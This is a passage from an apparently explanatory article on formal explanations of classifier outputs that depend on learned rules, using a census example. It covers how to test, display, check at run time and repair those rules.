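| Order of removal | Rule reported | What a reviewer would conclude |
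|---|---|---|
| r3, then r2 | r2 | The explanation rests on a reliable rule |
| r2, then r3 | r3 | The explanation rests on a false rule |

The explanation is the same in both rows, and r2 is enough to justify it. A reviewer who rejects the reported rule should therefore remove it from the constraint and run the check again before rejecting the explanation. Trying to remove the least trusted rules first also helps, because a doubtful rule then appears in the report only if the more trusted ones cannot replace it.

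### Testing the rules that matter

Once we know which rules an explanation used, we can test them on new records. If it used three rules and none has an exception in 1,000 records, the formula with m = 3 gives a bound of 0.41% per rule, compared with 1.06% when we test all 2,000 rules. Testing the three together as a single rule gives a bound of 0.3% on the share of records that break any of them. These bounds hold only if the test records did not influence the choice of rules or explanation. If an organisation reuses the same records for thousands of explanations, m grows with the number of different rules those explanations use.

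Another, more direct test doesn't use the rules. We can run the classifier on the new records that match the explanation and count how many get a different output. This ignores harmless violations, such as the divorced men that r1 wrongly excludes.

Both tests can still miss rare exceptions. About one in 550 people outside a family is married to a civilian. If the proportion is the same for men, a test with 250 matching records would include no such exception 64% of the time. A narrow explanation may match only a handful of records, so the direct test would show very little.

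### Showing people what the rule removed

An organisation could state each explanation as conditional on the rules it uses. For the separated man, the explanation would become "The list predicts under 50k for any man who is not in a family, provided that all such men are separated." This is accurate, but it brings back status, which r1 was supposed to remove. It is also longer than the original explanation, which listed three features and needed no conditions.

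An explanation doesn't need to state a constraint that readers already take for granted, such as that a date falls in exactly one month or that every husband is married. These constraints are the ones that really shorten explanations, because relying on an unfamiliar one mostly moves the missing information into a footnote.

Another option is to show a reviewer an input that the rule excluded. The algorithm of Yu and colleagues keeps a rule only after the solver finds a counterexample that appears without it, so the program only has to save that input. For r1, this would be a married man who is not in a family. A reviewer can more easily judge whether such a man could exist than whether r1 is true in general.

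However, the solver picks its counterexamples arbitrarily. In the small census example, 48 married men outside a family match {Relationship, Sex}, with different combinations of education, occupation and hours. If the solver returned one whose job was implausible for his education, the reviewer might approve r1 for the wrong reason. Asking the solver for the counterexample that differs least from the original input reduces this risk. In this example, that counterexample is the same man with only his status changed.

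This works less well with a learned detector, because the solver is likely to return static when the detector is removed, even if the detector also rejects genuine photographs. Amir and colleagues note that learning which inputs are realistic is often harder than the original classification task, so we should expect detectors to make such mistakes.

### Checking the constraint at run time

A program can also check the rules whenever a new input matches an explanation. If the input obeys them, the proof guarantees the classifier's output for that input, even if other inputs break the rules. If the input breaks a rule, the program reports that the explanation does not apply. With this check, a false rule reduces how many inputs the explanation covers but no longer makes the explanation false.

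The program should check only the rules that the explanation depends on. If the average input breaks about 19 of 2,000 rules, checking them all could exclude a large share of real inputs, usually because of rules unrelated to the explanation. For {Status, Sex}, the program needs to check only r2.

This check needs features that the explanation leaves out. For example, applying r1 to a man outside a family requires looking up his status, which is easy for a computer but impossible for a person who has only the short explanation. A program that has the whole input could just run the classifier, so the check is of little use for predicting the output. It is more useful for finding false rules, because each violation is a real input that proves a rule false.

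Databases have a similar problem when new records contradict old rules. *EviDC* (2026) gives an algorithm that updates denial constraints as records arrive. Some of these constraints compare two records. For those, the algorithm checks only pairs that include at least one new record, then finds the constraints that no longer hold and repairs them. Repairing a rule used in explanations might mean adding a condition, such as limiting r1 to men who have been married. That version would still be false for widowers, so a repaired rule needs testing again.

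Correcting a false constraint does not change the explanations people have already received. If an organisation records which constraints each explanation relied on, it can find the affected explanations and run the solver again with the corrected constraint. Some will still hold, while others will need another feature. Without this record, it would have to recheck every explanation it issued while the false constraint was in use.
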